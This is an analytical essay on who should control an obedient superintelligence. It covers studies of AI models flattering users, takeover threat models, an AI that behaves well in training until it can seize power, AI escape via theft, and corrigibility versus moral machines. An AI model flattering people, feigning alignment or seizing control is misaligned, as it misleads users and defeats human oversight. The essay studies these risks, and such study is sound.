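Herd's reasoning about what the machine would know is convincing, but it doesn't settle what the machine would tell Conrad. An intent-aligned system does what Conrad wants, and he enjoys praise. It might infer that he would rather not hear about the night porter, and avoid the subject without being told to. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery, but he concedes that some would, because leaders collect sycophants, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful subjects.

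Today's models often flatter people who haven't asked for it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writers 51% of the time. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models in conversations designed to elicit flattery, and their failure rates ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

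A short instruction can greatly change how frank an AI adviser is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions, then had a simulated user keep pressing it to accept wrong answers. It stayed accurate 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to agree and validate. Conrad could therefore get a frank adviser or a yes-man by writing a paragraph of instructions. But the 200 people who discussed politics with these versions, and the 198 who used them to improve their emails, found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying. In *FIGS*, a prompt that asked for accuracy reduced flattery in every model and made most of them colder.

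So far, there is little sign that more capable models are less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models, and average sycophancy rose from 1.43 to 1.83 before falling to 1.48. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, gave in to false pressure more often than GPT-4.1 (18% against 13%). That comparison is weak, because GPT-4.1 already accepted most statements as true and had little room to get worse. Herd is talking about far more capable systems, so these results don't refute him.

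Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with human ratings, since people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several open models at each stage of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly before this stage, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. If so, a ruler's engineers wouldn't get rid of it just by ignoring customer ratings.

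### What flattery does to judgement

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering AI felt about 25% more in the right afterwards, were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, and trusted the AI more. In another experiment, the effect was just as strong whether people believed the advice came from an AI or a person. It was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and Conrad would have good reason to think a superintelligence was objective.

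Flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose Conrad thinks his subjects are equally likely to be happy or miserable. If they are happy, 80% of their letters praise him, and if they are miserable, 40% do, out of fear. Each randomly drawn letter of praise should double the odds that they are happy. But his flattering AI adviser shows him only praise. If Conrad assumes the letters were drawn at random, then after five of them he puts the odds that his subjects are happy at 32 to 1, a probability of 97%, even if they are miserable. If he knew how the adviser had chosen the letters, he would learn nothing from them.

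Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a similar result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another example. Of those using an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got examples chosen without regard to their guesses. The ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted what people already believed, and they became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

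The best evidence on the other side is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they consulted the AI than if they got no advice. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. Making the AI more flattering weakened the effect but didn't reverse it, and people found the more flattering version less useful. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, as Conrad could if he knew how his machine chose the letters.

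The two sets of results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a frank one. The topics differed too. If Conrad asks whether killing the sparrows will save the harvest, even a flatterer will probably give him useful facts. If he asks whether he has treated the porter badly, he is like the participants who discussed their own quarrels. A flattering superintelligence could therefore prevent the famines that Herd blames on ignorance without changing a ruler's opinion of himself.

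### Honest advisers can lead to different places

Even a completely honest AI adviser wouldn't be neutral, because it would still have to choose which true things to mention. The critic who commented under the debate imagined an AI that points out the ruler's contradictions and offers to help him resolve them. With enough prodding, he might decide to make everyone happier. An equally truthful AI might instead tell him that he would feel more fulfilled if he read about Confucianism, Christianity, Scientology or a new ideology it had written for him. The critic thought today's models favour the first approach mostly because of who made them.

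The model can include a third event, conversion to a creed that closes off further questions, with rate c. The chance that sound reflection comes first is then e / (e + d + c). If e and c are both 1% a year and d is 0.1%, adding conversion lowers that chance from 91% to 48%, even though nobody has lied to Conrad or flattered him.

An adviser may also never get the chance to discuss the ruler's goals. Forethought points out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Conrad could insist on complete honesty about how to humiliate his rivals without ever asking whether he should.

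### What the Pentagon asked for

cousin_it's evidence that rulers want yes-men is a recent dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a court in California had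 found that a parallel label under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The dispute is good evidence that a powerful state may refuse to let an AI's maker limit what the state does with it, but much weaker evidence that states want flattery. A general who won't let an intelligence officer veto an attack may still want an accurate count of the enemy's tanks. The restrictions also came from a private company, and the government might have accepted the same limits from Congress. Finally, this was a single dispute involving one government, and courts could rule against that government.

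It counts more heavily against the hope that rulers will choose value-aligned machines, which would refuse some orders. It also bears indirectly on honesty, because a machine that never refuses an order will stop criticising Conrad if he tells it to.

### Whether everyone's reflection would end in the same place

Suppose Conrad does reflect, with a frank adviser and an open mind. If everyone who reflects well ends up with the same values, he and Ruth differ only in how likely they are to reach them. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of its draft essays thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would discover what is truly valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

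There are good reasons to expect some agreement. Many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and a superintelligence could tell them whose prediction is right. It could also point out mistakes in their reasoning. People may still disagree about ethics partly because human brains are bad at it; Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Conrad's machines could run billions of simulations of his reflection, each lasting millions of years. Herd expects most people to reach roughly the same conclusions after reflecting.

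Forethought is not convinced by the agreement we see now, because much of it is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any aim. People also adjust their morals to fit in, and a ruler with secure power faces no such pressure. In 1890, for example, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

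The history of moral progress is not much more reassuring. We judge the past by modern values, so history seems to have been moving towards them. If Germany had won the Second World War, people might now admire more authoritarian values. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens can't protest or strike, and engineers could design digital workers who never complain.

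Philosophy doesn't guarantee agreement either. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people would avoid learning them, or wouldn't act on them if they did. If there are none, people have only their own starting points and ways of reflecting. Two people who concluded that only happiness matters would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently, and which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best.

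Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off together in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles, unless something pulls them back. Someone who takes 10,000 paces in random directions typically ends up about 100 paces from the start. If each pace also brings him 1% of the way back to a landmark, he will typically be about seven paces from it, however long he walks. Shared human feelings or sound arguments might pull people's moral views together in a similar way, but nobody has shown how strongly.

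At seven paces apart, Ruth and Conrad may be close enough to agree that nobody should be hungry or tortured. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive therefore needs only a weak pull toward agreement and a ruler who starts reflecting soon. But Ruth and Conrad could still disagree about the best use of a galaxy, and if small differences there lose most of the value, as Forethought argues, both could reflect sincerely for a thousand years and each still find the other's future nearly worthless. They might then do better by bargaining over the galaxies, but a single controller doesn't need to bargain with anyone.

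## One controller, several rivals or everyone

Conrad could bargain with a second controller, but he would also have reason to fear one. Herd's hopes for secure power depend on Conrad having no rivals, and the argument from abundance depends on his having something to spare. If several people control powerful AIs, both assumptions may be false, and the number of controllers could matter more than whether any one of them is like Ruth or Conrad.

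### Whether rivals would use up the surplus

cousin_it doubts that post-scarcity could survive competition, because any rival who refuses to burn his share of the surplus on the contest gets taken over. Helping ordinary people makes a controller slightly worse at competing, so cousin_it expects the winners to be those who care about ordinary people least.

Herd replied that nobody can stockpile weapons forever without using them, so the intense rivalry should be fairly brief. He thought that even if it continued, 1% of an exponentially growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. That would be true only after the economy had doubled about seven times, and people who lose their wages before then could struggle.

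Giving away the 1% also weakens the giver against rivals. Suppose Ruth and Conrad start as equals and their economies grow equally fast, but each year Ruth gives away 1% of everything she owns and Conrad gives nothing. After ten years she is about 10% weaker than he is, after 69 years she is half as strong, and after 230 years a tenth as strong. Her giving would do little harm in a short contest but would ruin her in a long one, so Herd's 1% is safe only if the rivalry is brief.

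Economists have a standard model of such contests, in which each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending on the fight. If n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each spends the amount that is best for them given what the others spend, their total spending is

V × (n − 1) / n

Two rivals together spend half the prize's value competing for it, ten spend 90% and a hundred spend 99%. The remainder grows with the prize, as Herd expects. But if the biggest spender always wins, however narrow the lead, rivals spend the prize's full value on average, whatever its size, and cousin_it is right. So a lot depends on how much a small lead helps, and it could help a great deal if a slightly better AI can quickly build a much better one.

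### How people could lose out although every AI obeys

Rivalry could also hurt people without anyone fighting or seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly they can neglect human needs. Nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence, so its importance is easy to miss.

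For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because they work. If AI does the work, wages disappear and businesses serve whoever can still pay. Managers may want to keep people in charge of important decisions, but a company that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

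Governments change for similar reasons. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need of educated or contented citizens, much like a state funded by oil. Even a dictator has to worry that human soldiers and police officers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but obedient machines remove that worry. Culture loses a safeguard too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but if AIs can keep spreading it, it could survive without living followers.

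Each remedy can move the problem somewhere else. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people who used to fund the state would then depend on it, so power would shift from them to the state. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests in this way even if every AI follows its instructions exactly.

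People might stay rich while they control a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Growth alone doesn't rule this out. If someone's income rises by 10% a year and the price of energy rises by 15%, after thirty years they can buy only about a quarter as much energy as they could at the start.

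People can hand work to machines without losing power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. For example, someone who never looks at her pension fund still has power over it if she can move her money.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies, and if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition from new copies might push wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The essay guesses that everyone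 losing power, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than a few people ending up with extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

This is a good reason to think Conrad would keep his power, but it doesn't help his night porter, who owns no shares. The gradual process would leave most people dependent on the owners' goodwill, just as a coup would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, but anyone asking who should control a superintelligence is already assuming enough progress to build one.

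A single controller wouldn't face the competitive pressure behind this process. No rival would overtake Conrad if he kept human judges or set aside farmland for people to live on. But he wouldn't need anyone's labour either, so as soon as he took over, his subjects would no longer be protected by their usefulness.

### Why Herd fears a million controllers more than one

In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd imagines that AIs that follow orders spread to more and more people and can soon build better AIs and new weapons. Anyone could then tell their AI to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever did so first would probably win. He compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if nobody attacked. Fear of retaliation often keeps rivals peaceful,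 but it wouldn't deter an attack that left them unable to retaliate.

Abundance might make the game less harsh, because somebody with all she needs has little to gain from conquest. Suppose Ruth and Conrad each control a powerful AI, and these numbers show how good each outcome is for Ruth:

| | Conrad waits | Conrad attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth waits | 10 | 0 |
| Ruth attacks | 9 | 2 |

She likes peace best, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma for her. But if p is the chance that Conrad attacks, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) to her and attacking is worth 9(1 − p) + 2p, so attacking is better once p is above one in three. A kind person could therefore strike first out of fear, and if Conrad knows this, he has a reason to fear her too.

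Having more controllers strengthens the incentive to attack first. If Ruth has one rival with a 5% chance of attacking, she waits. With ten such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40%, and she does better by attacking first.

Herd also worries that the worst people would move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. A commenter objected that if the first attack wins, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop anyone else from building such an AI. Herd agreed that this might work but thought it could be bloody, so good people might delay until somebody worse had acted. He thinks humanity could survive a handful of AIs under a few governments for a while, as it has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

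Suppose each controller has a one in 10,000 chance per year of starting a catastrophic attack that nobody can stop. With nine controllers, the risk of an attack is about 9% over a century. With a million, an attack is practically certain within the first year. A million controllers would be as safe as nine only if each were about 110,000 times less likely to attack.

cousin_it rejects the assumption that nobody could stop them. Everybody else's technology advances too, so the power to threaten the whole world keeps moving out of a small group's reach. He points out that only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and that powerful states could kill on a huge scale long before those existed, as the Mongols did. He thinks the likeliest weapons for a small group are ones that spread by themselves, and that defences against them will keep improving. But he accepts that somebody might invent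 an exception.

Spreading AI could be unsafe if even one dangerous technology favours the attacker. If there are twenty dangerous technologies and each independently has a 95% chance of favouring the defender, the chance that all of them do is 36%. Herd thinks that preventing secret attacks would require watching almost everyone, and whoever did the watching would have the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

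cousin_it's own proposal has some of this, because he expects large authorities with stronger AIs to stop the biggest attacks, while ordinary people use their weaker AIs for self-reliance and small-scale resistance. He thinks the weaker AIs would still help, since people with some power of their own have usually fared better than people with none. Herd doubts that they would help much, because an authority that can stop any attack can probably crush any resistance. Weaker AIs could make people harder to oppress, as private guns might, but the extra resources needed would deter a ruler only if he had to economize, and Conrad doesn't have to because he has a whole star.

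They disagree less about the near future. Herd would spread AI widely until it could threaten humanity's existence, and he thinks the next generation of freely available models might well do more good than harm.

One reader of their debate suggested giving everyone access to the same powerful AI without giving anyone control of it. The public would set its rules, including a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, and no company or head of state could change them alone. Ruth could use it to cure her patients but not to conquer anyone. This would share most of the benefits without increasing the number of people able to attack others. The difficulty is stopping whoever has the servers from overriding the rules.

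### Trading galaxies

Controllers who keep the peace can also trade. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that most people will come to share the right values, but thinks the future could still be mostly great if some people do and can bargain with the rest. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them for a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money. People can make similar trades for moral reasons, when each side cares most about something the other side hardly values.

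Suppose two groups have equal claims to the 20 billion galaxies within reach. The homebodies care only about making the Milky Way a pleasant place to live. The settlers want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds, and value each galaxy equally. If they split every galaxy in half, each group gets half of what it wants. If the homebodies take the whole Milky Way and the settlers take everything else, the homebodies get all they want and the settlers get all but one 20-billionth of what they want.

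Both groups would gain from the trade even if the settlers began with only 1% of every galaxy. The settlers would go from 1% of what they want to almost 100%, and the homebodies would gain the last 1% of the Milky Way. The homebodies could demand more in return, but they want nothing else.

Trade is harder when both groups want every galaxy, because it then depends on whether the same resources can satisfy both sets of values. A group that values only bliss and a group that values only wisdom could agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. If those minds were 90% as good as possible by each group's standards, both would gain. Two religions that each want every galaxy for their own god have no such compromise, even though their values look more alike.

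| Groups with equal claims | If they split everything | After the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| Homebodies and settlers | 50% and 50% | 100% and almost 100% |
| Lovers of bliss and lovers of wisdom | 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% |
| Worshippers of rival gods | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

Trade can at best double what two equal groups get if both want everything. People with limited wants are much easier to satisfy, so Forethought recommends setting aside a small share of resources for them. Superintelligent negotiators could spot trades that people would miss and might be able to write contracts that nobody can break.

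However, if value grows with every galaxy, the people who care about that value have to compete with everyone else who wants galaxies, including the collectors and the self-copiers. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people whose wants never run out will be about ten times their share of the population. So if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might hold about 1% of what the people with endless wants control, leaving 99% to people with other aims.

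### What ten billion people could buy together

Many controllers might spend more on doing good than one would, even if they were all equally selfish. Forethought shows this by extending its model of the dictator who prefers simulations of himself to a shared good. Each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

Here x is a person's spending on their own comforts, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. The table compares the dictator with ten billion people who have the same preferences and divide the same $100 trillion equally.

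| Who decides | Comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Each of the ten billion people values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. But if they all agree to contribute, every dollar one person gives up puts ten billion dollars into the shared good, so the agreement is worth twice what it costs that person. With ten controllers, every dollar one person gave up would put only ten dollars into the shared good, so they would spend nothing on it, like the dictator. Forethought thinks people may value their private projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case far fewer people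 would have to cooperate.

Getting them to cooperate is the hard part, because everyone would prefer the others to pay. One person can block a contract that requires every signature, but if it requires only 90%, everyone hopes to be among the other 10%. People who can edit their own minds might even make themselves stop caring about the shared good so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

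Whether spreading power helps depends on what people want. Suppose each person wants one planet and doesn't care about owning a second. A single Conrad takes his planet and can use the remaining resources for anything he values even slightly, while ten billion Conrads may take ten billion planets before they spend anything on a shared good. If people instead give a fixed share of their wealth, as they roughly do now, the number of controllers makes no difference.

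Cooperation also helps people get more of what they all want, and some shared wishes are bad. Forethought's example is the excessive punishment of wrongdoers. The survey on fanaticism found enough support for eternal punishment to make this a serious worry, and a tax that could fund a happy civilisation could fund such punishment just as easily.

### What would ruin the bargain

Threats could turn trade into extortion. Suppose Ruth cares about animals and Conrad doesn't. He could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless she gives him some of her galaxies. She would have to either give up resources she would have used well or risk him carrying out the threat. She is less willing to make such threats herself, so the more decent side tends to lose even if no threat is carried out.

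If people carry out these threats, the suffering could outweigh everything good elsewhere, just as it could if fanatics held a small share of the universe. Forethought thinks it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that takes a lot of resources, but isn't sure that everybody would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. One advantage of having a single ruler is that he has no rivals to threaten him in this way.

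But a single ruler also has no reason to trade, so the settlers' values would count only if he happened to share them. A small group may also leave out important values because none of its members hold them. Suppose one person in a thousand would look for the best use of the universe. If controllers were random members of the public, the chance of at least one such person among them would be 0.1% with one controller, 1% with ten, and over 99.99% with ten thousand. Real controllers wouldn't be a random sample, so these odds could be far too high or too low.

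Including everyone isn't enough if the majority can ban what a minority values most. The homebodies might outvote the settlers and forbid them to leave, even though the settlers would take nothing the homebodies wanted. The date of the bargain matters too, because people who are still fairly poor might give up distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but may want those galaxies once they are rich.

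### Averaging a small group

Herd prefers a small, cooperative group to a single ruler. He thinks that roughly averaging its members' wishes would remove most of the risk of truly horrible values prevailing. Suppose each of seven controllers independently has a 5% chance of being terrible. The risk of terrible people being in control is 5% if one of them rules, but about one in 5,000 if all seven vote on everything, because terrible people would then need a majority.

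If the seven divide the universe between them instead of deciding together, there is a 30% chance that at least one terrible person gets a seventh of everything to use as he likes. For someone who most fears the worst outcomes, joint decisions by the seven are far safer than one ruler, but dividing the universe may be more dangerous than one ruler.

Averaging also has to give each person equal weight, however strong their wishes are. If a group of seven includes one sadist whose ill will is ten times as strong as each other member's goodwill, the sadist wins when the strengths are added up, because −10 + 6 = −4. If each member gets one vote instead, he loses six to one.

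Herd adds that the AI must prevent members from gaining anything by fighting each other for power. Otherwise one of the seven could take all the power, and that member would probably be the most ruthless. The members must also differ enough from each other. If there is a 5% chance that a terrible leader chooses all seven, fair voting among them leaves the risk at 5%. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as failing to see that their digital workers can suffer.

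A majority vote would overrule the rare sadist, but also the rare person who wants to find the best use of the universe. The seven could instead each take some galaxies and let a majority forbid cruelty everywhere. The sadist would keep his share but couldn't hurt anyone in it, and anyone who wanted to do something better with her share could do so without persuading the others.

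## What the answer means for racing, waiting and letting AI decide

Nobody controls a superintelligence yet, so the choices now are how fast to build one and whom, if anyone, it should obey. People who agree about the technical risks can still choose differently because they disagree about what a bad controller would do.

### Racing a rival

Suppose Ruth runs an AI project and Conrad runs a rival one. If she races, she will finish first but skip some safety work, and she has a 60% chance of getting an aligned superintelligence under her control. If she waits, the chance of alignment rises to 80%, but Conrad is then as likely as she is to control it. She counts her own future as 1 and a misaligned one, in which the machine pursues goals nobody intended, as 0. If Conrad's future is worth v to her, her options are worth

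racing: 0.6

waiting: 0.4 + 0.4v

If v is 0.9, waiting beats racing by 0.76 to 0.60. If v is 0.1, racing beats waiting by 0.60 to 0.44. The two are equal when v is 0.5, so Ruth would prefer waiting if she thinks Conrad's future would be more than half as good as hers, even if she doesn't admire him.

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka applies this reasoning to countries. He objects to people who want America to hurry to build advanced AI first because slowing down risks China aligning one with Xi Jinping's values. Since he expects most people to want good things on reflection, he gives Xi's future a high v. Hurrying would then raise the risk of a worthless future to avoid one nearly as good as the future America would build. He would still prefer an AI aligned with his own values, and he admits that the game theory is tricky. The commenter who would choose extinction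 over rule by Putin gives v a negative value, and on these numbers would race.

How much racing lowers the chance of alignment matters as much as v. If racing cut that chance to 40%, waiting would be at least as good even if Conrad's future were worthless. If racing cut it only to 78%, Ruth should race unless his future were worth at least 0.95.

v also depends on how Ruth measures value. If she cares mainly about the people now alive, v may well be 0.9. If she thinks value grows with every galaxy used, and she has a 2% chance of finding the best use for them while Conrad has 0.1%, his future is worth a twentieth of hers and she should race. But even on this view, v is 1 for two ordinary leaders who are equally unlikely to look for the best use. A leader therefore needs good evidence of being unusually wise before racing on these grounds, and most leaders probably overrate themselves. If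 Ruth puts v at 0.3 when it is really 0.7, she chooses a race worth 0.60 over an alternative worth 0.68.

Conrad is also choosing whether to race or wait. Suppose the 80% holds only if both of them wait. If only one races, that person has a 60% chance of getting an aligned machine. If both race, the chance of alignment falls to 50% and either could win. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Ruth.

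| | Conrad's future worth 0.1 | Worth 0.6 | Worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Only Ruth races | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only Conrad races | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

At 0.1, Ruth does better by racing whatever Conrad does, although both would prefer that neither raced. At 0.6, she should race only if she expects him to, so she would stop if he made a promise not to race that she could check. At 0.9, she should wait whatever he does, so two leaders who thought this well of each other wouldn't need a treaty.

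Habryka also warns against giving the future to whoever races fastest, because that would encourage people to endanger everyone else. He wonders whether the right answer is a commitment to destroy everything rather than let such a person have it, though only if that person really made disaster more likely. Suppose Conrad thinks Ruth's future is worth 0.1. He would gain by racing alone unless he thought she was at least 27% likely to carry out the threat. But carrying it out would mean giving up his future, and if she values that at 0.9, he has little reason to believe her. Ruth can easily wait because she thinks well of Conrad's future, but for the same reason she would find it hard to punish him for racing.

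### Whether a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover

Counting a misaligned future as 0 assumes that it would be worthless and that any tolerable person in control would do better. Tom Davidson questions this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough Forethought research note. He compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself, and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

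Davidson's argument starts with how people and AIs acquire their values. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, and people still often gain from both. Developers reward AIs for being helpful and kind, and can monitor their actions and even their reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. He therefore expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, though he doesn't conclude that they won't seek power.

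However, the people and AIs that take over the world are unlikely to be typical. If an AI takes over, its training must have failed in some way. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better and people average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AIs average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because we know much less about what they will want. If everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, the people who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. The AIs that take over are therefore worse than the people who do, even though AIs have better values on average.

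Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and cooperate with others. An AI might have learned to care about human welfare without learning to leave decisions to humans. If seizing power were no evidence about an AI's values, the AIs that took over would still average 1. Davidson expects a result in between, with a takeover being moderate evidence of bad values.

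People who seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Davidson and Herd both accept that such people would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone once they had won. But Davidson thinks a person is more likely than an AI to act out of revenge or sadism, and to make disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats. A ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid those mistakes.

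Davidson's main doubt is about future training. Developers are running out of internet text, so more of an AI's training may consist of tasks that software can score, such as programming. That would reward AIs for kindness, but also for staying on schedule and not wasting resources. An AI driven mostly by the last two might fill the universe with efficient work of no value to anyone. Davidson suggests training AIs to program in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes scoring how well the AIs treat them.

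Several critics thought he was too impressed by how nicely AIs behave. A clever enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because that would earn it a high score until it had a chance to take over. AIs also often learn goals their developers didn't intend. One AI trained to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers in the pictures instead. A superintelligence with an equally unintended goal might kill everyone as a side effect, whereas hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out.

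Another reader answered that no ruler has ever been able to do without other people. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed them, so this is weak evidence of what he would have done if he could have replaced them with machines. The critic replied that, beyond physical comfort, most of what people want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. The reader expected AIs to be better company than humans in every respect, including humour and kindness. If the critic is right, some people would survive almost any human takeover and could at least hope for something better, though this would do little to reassure someone who fears a ruler who keeps people alive to torment them.

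Ruth can include Davidson's argument in her calculation by giving a misaligned future the value m. Racing is then worth 0.6 + 0.4m and waiting 0.4 + 0.4v + 0.2m, so she should wait only if v is above 0.5 + 0.5m. If m is 0.5, Conrad's future must be worth more than 0.75 for waiting to be better. The better she expects a misaligned future to be, the more willing she should be to risk one to keep Conrad from winning. This is awkward because Davidson argues that people who seize power are dangerous, and Ruth may be one of them.

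If human controllers were on average worse than misaligned AIs, work on alignment would make things worse by giving those humans AIs that obeyed them. One reader drew roughly this conclusion, saying that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average outcome under human controllers with the average outcome under misaligned AIs. Another thought they should compare a world where alignment barely succeeds with one where it barely fails, because those are the cases that extra work can change. An AI that was only slightly misaligned might still share many human values.

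People on both sides of Davidson's argument have reason to support better security against the theft of powerful AI. Anyone who stole one would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or a government, and would probably be a worse controller than most. Better security also makes it harder for an AI to escape.

### A moral machine or an obedient one

Developers could also try to give a superintelligence good values, so that it would matter much less who ran it. cousin_it ranks this option below evenly shared power but above obedience. He thinks developers are about equally likely to make technical mistakes whether they aim for good values or obedience, so the difference between the two is the risk from the people in charge. If power corrupts Conrad, an obedient machine will still carry out his wishes, whereas a moral one would try to protect people from the results.

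Another participant in the discussion was unsure about the whole ranking. A moral machine would have to be good at philosophy, and nobody knows how to build one that is. At least some people make philosophical progress, and they might continue to with the help of obedient machines. The people in charge might also be more sensible than humanity as a whole, which could lose its ability to think clearly if AIs became good enough at persuasion. A small group would also find it easier to agree not to compete destructively.

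cousin_it replied that an obedient machine would need almost as much moral understanding. Conrad could lose his way by using the machine to change himself and it together, a little at a time. To avoid leading him astray, it would have to know what counts as manipulation and which subjects to keep away from. At that point, he thought, it would be about as hard to build as a moral machine.

A defender of obedience worried more about giving a machine the wrong morality. For example, developers might train an assistant never to write erotica, and a superintelligence based on it might decide that human sexuality is immoral and alter people to remove it. If the machine accepts correction, people can notice the mistake and fix it. "Don't interfere with being retrained" is also easier to get right than "do what is good", because a machine can obey it by doing nothing. The defender still wanted machines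 to become moral agents in the long run. cousin_it suspected that powerful people prefer obedience because it serves their interests. That may be true, but their motives don't affect whether the argument about mistakes is correct.

Some invented numbers show how the choice between a moral machine and an obedient one depends on the chance of a bad ruler. Suppose developers who try to build a moral machine have a 30% chance of getting morality wrong, with no way to correct it. With an obedient machine they make the same mistakes, but people catch half of them, leaving a 15% chance of failure. If a failed machine and a bad ruler both count as 0 and everything else as 1, the obedient machine is better if the chance of a bad ruler is below about 18%. Herd's estimate of 1–10% is below that limit, while the 50% or more implied by the May reply to Habryka is far above it. If a bad ruler counts as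 −10, the limit drops to 1.6%, and the moral machine is better across most of Herd's range.

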